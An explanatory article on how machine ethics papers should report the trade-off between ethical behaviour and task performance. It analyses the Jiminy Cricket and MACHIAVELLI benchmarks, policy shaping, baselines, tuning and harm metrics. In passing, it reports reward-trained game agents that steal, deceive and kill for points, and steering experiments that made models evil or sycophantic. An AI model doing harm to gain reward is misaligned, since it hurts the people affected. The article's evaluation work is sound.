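# How to report the trade-off between ethical behaviour and task performance in machine ethics research

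## What a claim of ethical gain at low cost consists of

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that tries to build machines whose behaviour is morally acceptable. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, define its subject as the consequences that machine behaviour has for human users and other machines. Much of the work is theoretical, but some researchers change a working system to make it behave better and measure what happens. The ethical gain of this change, or intervention, is the improvement in measured behaviour relative to a named comparison system. The task cost is whatever the system loses in performance at its job. Such papers often report a large gain at little or no cost.

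To make such a claim, a researcher needs a test that scores both ethical behaviour and task performance, and in 2020 the field had none. Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, typically an example scenario or two. The survey found no benchmarks, no agreement on what the correct output would be, and few data sets, and it called for benchmarks specific to each domain. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) also found "no generally accepted test cases" and reported that researchers were using philosophers' dilemmas instead. In the trolley problem, the driver of a runaway trolley must steer towards five workers or towards one. In another dilemma, a care robot has to decide whether it may lie to a patient to get them to exercise. A dilemma shows which option a system picks,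 but it usually includes no task that the system could do well or badly, so it can't show how much task performance is lost by picking the more ethical option.

Two benchmarks made of text games, Jiminy Cricket (2021) and MACHIAVELLI (2023), give each playthrough one score for progress and another for harm.

### Agents that learn from reward

The agents in these games mostly learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets a numerical reward. In a text adventure, the observation is a paragraph describing a room and the action is a short command such as "move rug". The reward is usually zero, but the agent gains points for solving a puzzle and loses points for dying. An episode is one playthrough, which ends when the game ends or the agent runs out of steps.

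A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: in each situation it gives every available action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so that episodes bring in more reward. Many agents do this through Q-values. Q(c,a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect from now on if it takes action a in context c, with distant rewards counting for somewhat less. A formula called softmax then turns these estimates into probabilities:

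P(a) = exp Q(c,a) / Σ exp Q(c,b), where the sum runs over all candidate actions b.

The agent is more likely to choose actions with higher estimates, but it sometimes tries others. Moral considerations affect its choices only if someone builds them in. Otherwise, an agent that learns a game well will steal if the game awards points for theft.

### Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built the benchmark in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company. Graduate and undergraduate students learned the games' programming language, then spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling the places where something morally relevant happens. Because the labels are in the code, the game can output them whatever path the agent takes.

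Each label has three parts. Valence is positive or negative. The target, which the paper calls the "focal point", is either the agent itself or others. Severity runs from 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, theft or injury 2, and trespassing or lying 1. A failed attempt scores one degree lower, so attempted theft scores 1. The labels are *pro tanto* judgements, meaning that an act is marked down for its bad aspect even if a good reason might outweigh it, as when an agent steals a key for a good purpose.

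Agents tend to get stuck early in these games, so they would miss most of the labels if they always started at the beginning. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore start play 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through an expert's walkthrough, the list of commands that wins the game. As a result, a baseline agent encountered 240% more distinct moral labels.

The walkthroughs also allow a rough check on whether ethical behaviour and score conflict. Of the walkthrough actions that earn reward, 17.2% are immoral. An agent that refused all of them would have to find another route or go without the points, so it may well score lower, at least if it plays well enough to reach those actions.

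Two numbers come out of each episode. The harm score, which the paper calls Immorality, adds up the severities of all negative actions towards others. Percent completion is

100 × (s_a − s_k) / (s_max − s_k),

where s_a is the agent's final score, s_k the score already on the board at the starting point, and s_max the most the game can give. An agent that takes over at 40 points in a 100-point game and finishes on 43 has completed 5%.

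### How CALM plays, and how CMPS restrains it

The baseline agent in Jiminy Cricket is CALM, which Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Keep CALM and Explore* to deal with the huge number of possible commands in text games. The adventure game *Zork I*, for example, recognises 697 words, which makes about 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them gibberish.

In CALM, a language model, GPT-2, reads the latest text and proposes commands, 30 of them in the original version. Yao and colleagues trained it on 426 transcripts of people playing text games, so it proposes commands a person might try. A second network estimates a Q-value for each command, softmax converts the Q-values into probabilities, and the agent uses these to draw one command. If the game gives its standard reply to an invalid command, the agent tries another candidate. For Jiminy Cricket, Hendrycks and colleagues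 retrained the command generator without the 25 test games and limited each episode to 100 actions.

Their intervention is Commonsense Morality Policy Shaping, or CMPS. Policy shaping means changing the agent's choices directly and leaving the game's reward alone. CMPS adds one step between the Q-values and the softmax. A separate language model, fine-tuned on a collection of everyday moral judgements called ETHICS, reads each proposed command as a sentence ("I" plus the command) and returns a score f(a) for how immoral it sounds. The agent then works with adjusted values:

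Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) − γ·1[f(a) > τ]

The term 1[f(a) > τ] equals one if the score is above a threshold τ and zero otherwise, so only flagged commands lose γ. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10.

An invented example shows how heavy that penalty is. Suppose three commands have Q-values of 3, 2 and 1, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the classifier flags the first command, its Q-value drops to −7 and its probability falls to about 0.01%, so the agent will almost never choose it. The probabilities of the other two rise to about 73% and 27%.

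If the classifier flags every candidate action, they all lose 10, so the differences between them stay the same and the agent behaves as it would without a conscience. The classifier scores only the command, not its context, so "take knife" gets the same score in the agent's own kitchen and in somebody else's. The threshold is not entirely independent of the test, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose τ = 0.39 using the benchmark's labels, which are meant only for evaluation. They picked the value at which the classifier wrongly flags 10% of the actions without an immoral label in the expert walkthroughs.

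The penalty applies throughout training as well as at the end, so CMPS learns its Q-values from a different history of play, in which it mostly avoided flagged commands. To find out how much a better classifier would help, Hendrycks and colleagues also ran an "oracle" version, which replaces the classifier's prediction with the benchmark's label.

Averaged over all games and starting points, the results were:

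| Agent | Harm per episode | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| NAIL (hand-written rules) | 2.59 | 0.88 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| CMPS | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| CMPS with oracle | 0.13 | 3.52 |
| Human expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100 |

Compared with CALM, CMPS reduces harm by 1.23 points per episode and lowers completion by 0.04 percentage points. One theft scores 2 points, so the ethical gain is equivalent to a bit more than half a theft per episode.

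### MACHIAVELLI, and shaping an agent after training

Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI in 2023. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent picks from the choices each scene offers, so it doesn't need a command generator. Points and achievements measure its progress.

MACHIAVELLI measures ethical behaviour in three ways. Power adds up the agent's influence on the world from four sources: physical energy, money, other characters' well-being and social standing. Disutility counts the scenes in which the agent's action makes other characters worse off. Violations are breaches of specific moral rules, in thirteen categories that include deception, stealing, killing and spying. Each violation adds one to the total, so a killing counts the same as a trespass, whereas in Jiminy Cricket the killing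 would count three times as much.

The benchmark sets aside 30 games for testing. Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of them because each agent needs several hours of training per game.

Pan and colleagues had already built an agent with an artificial conscience for these games, on much the same principle as CMPS:

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λ·1[f(s,a) > γ]

In this formula, γ is the threshold and λ is the size of the penalty, whereas in Jiminy Cricket γ was the penalty. The formulas also differ in substance, because f now takes both the scene s and the action as input, which lets context affect its output.

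Both of these methods act during training. If a researcher wants a stricter or more lenient agent, they have to train a new one. Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to avoid that, so they leave the trained agent untouched and step in only at test time, when it plays. They train a separate classifier for each attribute, such as deception, on games outside the test set. When the agent reaches a choice, the classifier scores every option, and a softmax over the reversed scores produces a second set of probabilities, P_attribute, which favours the options that look least deceptive. (For several attributes at once, the method averages their probabilities.) The final policy mixes the two:

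π(a) = (1 − α)·P_RL(a) + α·P_attribute(a)

P_RL is what the reward-trained agent would do on its own. It fully determines the choice at α = 0, while at α = 1 the classifier does and the game's reward has no influence.

Mixing is gentler than a penalty of 10. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent must choose between lying and telling the truth. The trained agent would lie with probability 90%, and the classifier's distribution gives lying 5%. With α = 0.5 the agent lies 47.5% of the time, and with α = 0.2 it lies 73% of the time. However good the classifier is, the probability of lying can't fall below (1 − α) times its original value, so an agent that starts with a high probability of taking a bad action will still take it fairly often until α gets close to 1. In exchange, the researcher can vary α to get a range of agents from one trained agent, each with its own harm and score.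 A paper that uses the method has to report either that range or a reason for the setting it picked.

Both benchmarks are still in use, Jiminy Cricket through a successor. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from late 2025, ranks leading AI models by risk using six tests, which include MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from Jiminy Cricket's successor, *TextQuests*. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built TextQuests from the same 25 games and harm annotations, but for large language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 made 37.8% progress without help and 70.0% with the games' official hint booklets. These figures aren't comparable with CALM's 3.68%, because TextQuests measures progress by checkpoints instead of points and allows up to 500 steps. But they make it hard to argue that the games are too difficult for an agent to make meaningful progress.

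### What lies behind "without sacrificing performance"

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that their method steered agents towards moral behaviour "without sacrificing performance". Taken literally, this is slightly inaccurate, because average completion fell from 3.68% to 3.64%. They mean that the fall is too small to matter, which may be right but is a judgement.

The strict version of "better at no cost" is Pareto dominance. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Imagine three agents:

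| Agent | Harm | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 8 |

B dominates C because it has less harm and more completion, so nobody who cares only about these two measures has a reason to pick C. Neither A nor B dominates the other. B has half the harm of A but one percentage point less completion, so whether B is better depends on how much a point of completion is worth. A and C don't dominate each other either. CMPS compares with CALM roughly as B compares with A, but with a much smaller loss of completion.

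That comparison uses averages, but Hendrycks and colleagues also publish results for each game, which are more mixed. CMPS dominates CALM in 12 of the 25 games, and CALM dominates CMPS in one, *Cutthroats*. In the other 12, the agent that does less harm also completes less of the game. In *Sherlock*, for example, CMPS reduces harm from 2.25 to 1.56 but also lowers completion from 4.40% to 2.30%. Average completion is nearly the same for both agents because gains in some games cancel losses in others.

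The average reduction in harm is also unevenly distributed across games. Harm falls from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*, and by the same per-game figures these two games account for just over half of the total reduction. The largest single reduction is in *Starcross*, where neither agent makes any progress (completion is slightly below zero for both), so there was hardly any performance to lose. Harm falls in 22 of the 25 games (the paper's text gives 23), so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on these two games, though its size partly does.

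The result also depends on the comparison agent. Compared with the random agent, which picks among the same proposed commands without having learned anything, CMPS cuts harm by 0.85 instead of 1.23, and its completion is higher instead of slightly lower.

The headline harm score leaves out harm to the agent itself and gives no credit for good deeds. It also treats one killing as equal to three trespasses, although Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a researcher could weight acts as bad as murder a hundred times more heavily than theft. Because the score is a raw total, a more capable agent can raise it just by getting further into the game. One response is to divide harm by completion, as Hendrycks and colleagues do in their "relative immorality" measure.

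Completion measures only the points scored in these particular games, whereas an "alignment tax" in language model research concerns abilities in general. Both agents' completion is also below 4%. An intervention that doesn't lower the score of an agent stuck near its starting point could still greatly lower the score of one that plays well, because only the second would regularly reach the immoral actions that the games reward.

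A difference as small as 0.04 could be due to chance. Each method went through 125 experiments, one for every combination of game and starting point, and the reported figures average the last 50 episodes of training. But learning agents vary by chance from one training run to the next, which is why Yao and colleagues had trained CALM five times per game, with a different random seed each time. The Jiminy Cricket averages are reported without error margins. They would be consistent with no true loss of performance, and might also be consistent with a loss several times larger than the one reported, or with a small gain.

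## Choosing the agents to compare against

A gain in ethical behaviour or a loss in task performance is relative to a second agent, which the report has to name. For instance, the gain of CMPS is almost a third smaller when measured against random play than against CALM. One comparison agent is rarely enough, because researchers need different comparisons to answer different questions.

### What each agent is for

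Comparing against the unmodified agent isolates the effect of the intervention if the architecture, training, games, and rule that turns Q-values into actions all stay the same. CALM and CMPS meet this condition fairly well, since both use the same command generator, train for up to 15,000 steps and get 100 actions per episode. Hendrycks and colleagues let NAIL, the agent with hand-written rules, play for 300 steps, so it had up to three times as long to collect points and do damage. Its harm score of 2.59 is therefore hard to compare with CALM's 3.13. If a study covers several test sets, the unmodified system needs a score on each. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for the side effects of steering language models, puts the unsteered model's results for every dataset in the top row of its figures.

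A random agent shows how much of a score takes no skill, which varies a lot between benchmarks. In the Infocom games, a player has to come up with the right command, and random play completes 0.88%. In MACHIAVELLI, the player picks from a list of choices and the story usually moves on, so random picking collects about 12% of the available points. Papers should also define "random". The random agent in Jiminy Cricket is CALM with random weights in its Q-network. It still tends towards commands that people type in such games, so it would probably beat an agent that strings words together blindly. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, describes random baselines as "very simple to run", so papers have little reason to leave one out.

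The comparison should also include a simple intervention, to show whether the elaborate one is worth the trouble. For a language model, this can be a few sentences in the prompt asking it to behave well. For an agent that learns from reward, it can be a fixed penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the morality classifier flagged an action. Harm fell from 3.13 to 2.15 and completion stayed at 3.68%. The penalty achieved 80% of CMPS's reduction in harm (calculated from their table), without CMPS's small drop in completion. CMPS does 0.25 points less harm per episode than the penalty, and somebody choosing between the two would care more about this figure than about CMPS's gain over CALM. A penalty of a different size might have narrowed or widened the gap.

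Comparing a new method with the best earlier one shows whether the new one is progress. Researchers should run the earlier method themselves on the same games, because a result copied from an older paper depends on that paper's games, step limits and code.

An oracle reads the benchmark's own labels, but the term is used for two quite different agents. The one in Jiminy Cricket works inside CMPS, and its results suggest that a perfect classifier would remove nearly all the harm and lower completion by 0.16 percentage points. The oracle that Mujtaba and colleagues used on MACHIAVELLI picks actions to minimise violations and, judging by its near-random score, ignores the game's points. It shows roughly how low violations can go, but not how many points an agent that plays well would lose if it had a perfect conscience. Measuring that loss would require combining an oracle with the trained agent.

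The second kind of oracle is still useful for judging a classifier. When Mujtaba and colleagues let their deception classifier make every choice, deception fell to 64.56% of the random agent's level, while the oracle reduced it to 33.78%. The classifier achieved a bit more than half of the reduction possible with perfect labels. For unfairness, the figures are 89.85% and 22.64%, so the classifier achieved only 13% of the possible reduction. The unfairness classifier is also the least accurate, at 67%, while all the others are above 86%.

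Finally, the comparison should include a human player. The expert walkthroughs in Jiminy Cricket contain few unnecessary immoral acts, so their harm score of 14.12 is roughly the harm needed to earn every point. CMPS's lower score of 1.90 doesn't make it meaningfully more ethical than the expert, since it makes very little progress in the game. Mujtaba and colleagues have no human comparison, so their results don't show whether a good player could score highly in their ten games while keeping violations low.

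### The MACHIAVELLI results with random play subtracted

Mujtaba and colleagues trained one agent per game for 50,000 steps on reward alone. They also trained a second set of agents on the same ten games with Pan and colleagues' artificial conscience. This is better practice than copying the old results. In their own method, test-time shaping, α is the weight given to the classifier in each choice.

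In the table below, points are a percentage of those available in each game. Violations, power and disutility are random-normalised, meaning they are percentages of the random agent's count, so a score of 100 matches random play. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives reward above random, which is an agent's points minus the random agent's 11.98. The figure in brackets is this reward as a share of the reward-trained agent's 17.69.

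| Agent | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility | Reward above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 | 176.62 | 17.7 (100%) |
| Training-time conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 | 106.26 | 15.7 (89%) |
| Shaping, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 | 117.89 | 7.2 (41%) |
| Shaping, α = 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 98.9 | 106.85 | 4.7 (27%) |
| Shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 | 102.48 | 3.6 (20%) |
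| Shaping, α = 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 94.8 | 102.44 | 2.9 (17%) |
| Shaping, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 89.9 | 97.80 | 1.0 (6%) |
| Shaping, α = 1.0 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 | 96.37 | −0.1 (0%) |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 12.84 | 103.58 | 100.96 | 97.89 | 0.9 (5%) |
| LLaMA 2 7B, ethical prompt | 12.39 | 96.98 | 99.35 | 100.61 | 0.4 (2%) |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 | 66.40 | 1.1 (6%) |
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 (0%) |

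An agent that chooses at random scores 11.98 points, so the trained agent gained 17.69 of its 29.67 points by learning the game. Shaping at α = 0.5 scores 15.6, which keeps 3.62 of the gained points, or 20%, while the training-time conscience keeps 89%. The percentages are similar for the games' achievements, at 23% for shaping and 93% for the conscience. Without the random agent in the bottom row, shaping would seem to keep about half of the trained agent's points.

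In its conclusion, the paper reports "an average 62-point reduction in ethical violations" for the α = 0.5 agent. These are points on the violation scale, not game points, and the arithmetic is right (162.05 minus 100.1 is 61.95). But the random agent achieves a reduction of 62.05 because it never learned to play, so shaping has only brought total violations back to about the level of an untrained agent. A reader who sees only the two agents in the paper's subtraction will mistake the reduction for a large ethical gain.

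The figure also looks less impressive when compared with the conscience, which removes 56.35 of the 62.05 units by which the reward-trained agent exceeds random play, or 91%. Moving from the conscience to shaping at α = 0.5 removes another 5.6 units and loses another 12 game points, about two thirds of everything the agent had learned. At α = 0.2, shaping does worse than the conscience on both points and total violations, although the difference in violations is tiny and shaping has the lower power score.

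Another experiment in the same paper makes an even better control, though Mujtaba and colleagues ran it for a different purpose. To show that their method can steer in both directions, they reversed the classifiers to favour the options that looked most deceptive, most violent and so on. At α = 0.4, this reduced the reward-trained agent's total violations from 162.05 to 109.3, although it would be expected to increase them. Steering towards wrongdoing therefore lowers the total by 53 units, almost as much as the 60 units from steering away from it. The game points are nearly equal too, at 17.1 and 16.7. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the increase in violations for this agent as "less pronounced", but in their tables the total falls at every setting they report.

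Mixing any second signal into the agent's choices probably disrupts what it has learned, including how to score by doing harm. If so, most of the 62-unit reduction would come from playing worse, and only a small part from the classifier's ability to identify unethical actions. The way the agents select actions might also contribute. If the reward-trained agent always takes its highest-valued action while the shaped agents sample from probabilities, some of the difference is unrelated to the classifier. Running the shaped agent at α = 0 with the same sampling rule would show whether this is the case. A plain mixture of trained and random play would be a cleaner control than reversed classifiers.

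These totals are somewhat unfair to the method, though, because each shaped agent targets a single attribute and the total averages over all of them. An agent that avoids killing may lie more, since the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative, and Mujtaba and colleagues did find such negative correlations. On the targeted attribute itself, the direction of steering matters a great deal. The reward-trained agent scores 141.78 for deception. At α = 0.4, the score is 84.48 with steering away from deception and 128.46 with steering towards it. At α = 0.5, the shaped agents score 78.91 for deception and 75.32 for intending harm, compared with 98.38 and 113.78 for the conscience. Random play scores 100 on both by definition, so forgetting how to play the game could not explain the shaped agents' lower scores.

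Mujtaba and colleagues also acknowledge that the improvement "comes at the cost of reduced game performance". They plot points against violations for a range of α and leave the choice of α to whoever applies the method. Unlike the training-time conscience, their method has a strength that can be adjusted without retraining. An operator who can't retrain an agent can't use the conscience, however well it scores. For that operator, the relevant comparisons are with other test-time methods, and the prompts are the only ones in the table.

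The results support the claim that shaping gives adjustable control over one chosen attribute without retraining, but greatly reduces the score. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that shaping outperforms earlier methods in ethical behaviour.

### An ethical prompt on an old model

Pan and colleagues' language-model agents ran on GPT-4. Mujtaba and colleagues replaced it with LLaMA 2 7B, a small 2023 model with open weights, to make the study easier to reproduce and less dependent on closed models. That is a reasonable motive, since a company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. But LLaMA 2 7B can hardly play. It scores 0.9 points above random, so an ethical prompt can barely lower its performance, and the comparison can't show how much such a prompt would lower a competent agent's.

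The ethical prompt asks the model to be altruistic, to refrain from lying, stealing and harming, and not to be power-hungry. It lowers violations from 103.58 to 96.98, below the 100.1 of the shaped agent at α = 0.5, which scores about three points more in the game. Mujtaba and colleagues also tried having the model reason about each action first. This scored 11.92 points without the ethical request and 12.26 with it, and the paper suggests prompt design and model size as possible causes.

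The two main prompts differ in more than ethics. The ordinary prompt lists the game's target achievements and asks which action would best help complete them and maximise points. The ethical prompt, as printed in the appendix, replaces the achievements with a list of target behaviours and asks which action best fits those. It never asks the model to play well. With a stronger model, dropping the original task could by itself lower the score, and a reader would attribute the loss to ethics. A cleaner test would keep the original task and add the ethical request.

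Reproducibility doesn't require a model this weak. Llama 3.1 8B, which is also open and nearly the same size, came out in 2024, more than a year before the study. GPT-5's results in TextQuests show that newer models can make real progress in text games. A baseline at the level of random play can't show whether a capable model, asked to behave ethically, would beat a shaped agent on both measures, which is the obvious question for a reader in 2026.

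### How prompting compares with editing the model

Research on steering language models gives some reason to take prompts seriously. Steering here means changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to push its output in some direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen ways of getting a model to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers, using 500 concepts per setting and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

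A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept is present, whether the answer fits the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

and counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A method that forces the concept in and ruins the answer gets nothing, so the measure has a task cost built into it.

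Prompting scored highest, with an average of 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, scored 0.615, and a related method, LoReFT, scored 0.741. The best steering method, which Wu and colleagues designed, scored 0.543. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features meant to correspond to single concepts, scored 0.165 despite the great interest in them at the time.

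The tuning, if anything, favoured the steering methods, which still scored lower than prompting. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. They gave prompting a single attempt, with a prompt that another language model had written. With the larger model, prompting's score rose from about 0.71 to 1.07, while LoRA's fell slightly. A small model can therefore make prompting look worse than it is, which is another reason to be wary of the LLaMA 2 result.

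Prompting has since lost its clear lead. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a steering method to imitate the changes that a prompt causes inside the model, with a strength that varies from word to word. In one AxBench setting for each of two models, it scored 0.871 and 1.120, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. In a test of formatting instructions, the best steering variants beat prompting on two of four models and lost on the other two, by 14 percentage points in the worst case. Combining steering with the prompt was more accurate than prompting alone on all four, though it made some models' answers less coherent. Machine ethics researchers could likewise compare an intervention with an ethical prompt and also test whether adding it to the prompt improves the results.

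Heyman and Vandeputte also tested character traits, which are closer to ethics than bridges. They steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up, and compared the methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieves. The new method brought out the traits more strongly than prompting did on all three, with scores of 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 against 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6, though two of these differences are only about one point. Comparing behaviour at equal coherence is a good design because no method can win by making the text incoherent.

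Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench's comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They used human-tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to choose and label the features, and they tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the sites, sparse autoencoders then matched AxBench's LoRA score but still scored below prompting. However, they did not rerun LoRA on their new concepts. Prompting scored higher on these concepts than it had in AxBench, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too.

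They add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. This complaint is reasonable for a study of what happens inside a model, but not for a claim that a method is a good way to control behaviour, because a user can write a prompt regardless of why it works. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call the prompting result "undeniably important for most practical applications".

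Reported scores for fine-tuning have risen even more than those for steering. AxBench reported about 0.64 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B. Heyman and Vandeputte list a later LoRA variant at 0.793, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a LoRA whose training rate the researchers selected by steering score. The set-ups may differ, so some of the increase may not be due to tuning. Still, beating LoRA meant something quite different in November 2026 than in January 2025, so a paper that claims to have done so has to name the variant and describe the tuning.

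This evidence means researchers can't assume that an ethical prompt will do worse than other methods in MACHIAVELLI, though it doesn't show that the prompt would do better. Mentioning a concept in one answer is much easier than staying honest through a long game that rewards lying.

### What happens to gains when someone tunes the baseline

The best evidence on neglected baselines comes from research on optimizers, the rules by which training adjusts a network's weights. Many papers have reported optimizers that are faster than AdamW, the standard one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) carefully tuned and tested 11 optimizers and found much smaller gains over AdamW than earlier papers had reported. It attributes many of the reported speed-ups to insufficient tuning. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the largest in the study, even the best alternatives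 were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) concludes from several large comparisons that one family of newer optimizers still outperforms AdamW across a range of conditions, and that the size of the advantage depends heavily on the protocol. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore exaggerate a real effect as well as create a false one, and the same may happen in comparisons that test ethical interventions.

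The same result can look very different depending on the baseline. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that speed up the software running language models, the best version of one routine is 10.6 times as fast as the naive file the agent started from, but 2.03 times as fast as the sensible version that the search had actually improved on. The researchers cite the second figure and set up their system to quarantine any ratio above 10 as suspicious. Machine ethics has a similarly weak baseline in agents trained only on reward in games that reward harm, since almost any other agent looks ethical by comparison.

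### Equal tuning, data and compute

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines a strong baseline as one tuned with at least as much care and compute as the proposed method. It also recommends stating the budget. Its two-sentence example states that every algorithm got 30 validation runs across three scenarios and that the final results use fixed settings on five held-out seeds.

Extra attempts produce a gain even when there is nothing to find. Suppose a method has n possible settings with results v₁ to vₙ, sorted from worst to best. If a researcher tries k settings at random, with repeats allowed, the expected best result is

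Σ vᵢ · [(i/n)^k − ((i−1)/n)^k].

If a method has four settings that score 10, 12, 14 and 20, and each attempt picks one at random with repeats allowed, a single attempt scores 14 on average. The best of two attempts averages 16, and the best of four averages about 18. A researcher who tries four settings for the new method and one for the baseline would therefore report an improvement of about four points on average, even if the two methods were identical.

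*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), which reports results from the AlgoPerf benchmark, shows how to disclose this. The researchers ran 100 configurations of each of four optimizers and plotted the expected best result for every tuning budget from 1 to 100 configurations. They drew one curve for a single configuration used on all tasks and another for configurations chosen separately for each task. The same distinction applies to text games, where an α chosen separately for each game would look better than one α used for all ten.

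Researchers should run such a search for both methods in a comparison. Mujtaba and colleagues report six values of α for shaping but only one setting for the conscience. Since the conscience already reaches 105.70 violations with 27.65 points, a somewhat harsher penalty might well reduce violations to 100 while keeping more than the 15.6 points that shaping retains. Testing this would require a sweep over penalties and thresholds. The search also needs a stated target, because the setting that maximises points will usually differ from the one that minimises violations. The search should use games other than the test games.

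Giving agents equal data mainly means giving them equal access to moral labels. Hendrycks and colleagues did this well when comparing policy shaping with the reward penalty, since both methods used the same kind of morality model and differed only in where they applied its output. In the MACHIAVELLI study, the methods differ in both timing and classifier. The conscience uses Pan and colleagues' original classifier, while shaping uses newly trained ones built on a different language model. Giving both methods the same classifier would separate the effect of timing from the effect of better moral judgement. Wu and colleagues took a similar precaution with sparse autoencoders, which normally need no labels, by adding a version that used the labelled examples to pick its features. It did slightly worse than the original, which ruled out a lack of labels as the reason for the method's weak results.

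Papers should report training steps, actions per episode and calls to any additional model, and give each agent the same compute budget where the design permits. Where it doesn't, the COSEAL guidelines suggest a useful technique from algorithm tuning, which is to run the simple method with two, four and ten times the budget and see how it compares. In a text game, the simple method could be the reward penalty, and the extra budget could go into trying more penalty sizes or training for longer.

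## Measuring ethical behaviour

After choosing comparison agents, researchers need to quantify how ethically each one behaves. At least six measures are in use, and the choice of measure can change which of two agents ranks as more ethical.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Raw count | How many violations does the agent commit per episode? |
| Severity-weighted sum | How much harm does it do if worse acts count for more? |
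| Random-normalised score | Does it do more harm than an agent that never learned the task? |
| Relative immorality | How much harm comes with each percentage point of progress? |
| Share of episodes with any violation | How often does something go wrong? |
| Worst-decile mean | How bad is the worst tenth of episodes? |

Suppose two agents play ten episodes each. The first commits one violation in every episode, while the second commits none in the first nine and ten in the last. Both have the same raw count, averaging one violation per episode. The second agent looks far better on the share of episodes with any violation (10% against 100%), but far worse on the worst-decile mean (10 violations against 1).

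Severity weights can also change the ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a variant of CMPS called Utility Shaping, which flags a command when a language model rates it as too unpleasant instead of too immoral. Its harm score is 2.44, clearly worse than CMPS's 1.90. But if we count only acts of severity 3, such as killing, Utility Shaping does less harm, scoring 0.040 against 0.054. On these figures, it would rank above CMPS if the most severe acts counted about 40 times as much as they do now, which would make a killing as bad as 60 thefts. The most severe acts are so rare for both agents that the difference could be chance. A paper that publishes the harm at each severity level lets readers apply their own weights.

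Harm scores are easier to read when they are normalised against a random agent. As a percentage of the random agent's 2.75, the Jiminy Cricket averages are 114 for CALM, 69 for CMPS and 513 for the human expert, so CALM does slightly more harm than random play. But the expert's 513 is no fairer than the original 14.12, because the expert does most of that harm in the course of finishing the game.

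### Harm per unit of progress

The random agent does about a fifth as much total harm as the expert, but only because it makes almost no progress, so its lower total doesn't show that it behaves more ethically. Road-safety researchers deal with a similar problem by counting accidents per mile, since a person can avoid crashing simply by not driving.

Relative immorality applies the same idea by dividing harm by percent completion. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the result as the harm done for each additional percent of progress. The expert scores 14.12 / 100, or 0.14, and the random agent scores 2.75 / 0.88, or 3.12. CALM scores 0.85 and CMPS 0.52. This ordering makes much more sense, at least for the expert and the random agent.

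However, the ratio is only a fair correction if harm grows in proportion to progress, and in these games it doesn't. When Hendrycks and colleagues plotted both over an episode, harm rose steadily while progress slowed. An agent that gets stuck keeps taking and breaking things without scoring. Suppose an agent makes all its progress, 4%, in the first 50 actions and does one point of harm every 50 actions. Its relative immorality is 0.25 if the episode ends after 50 actions and 0.50 if it ends after 100. Two papers with different step limits could therefore report quite different ratios for the same agent.

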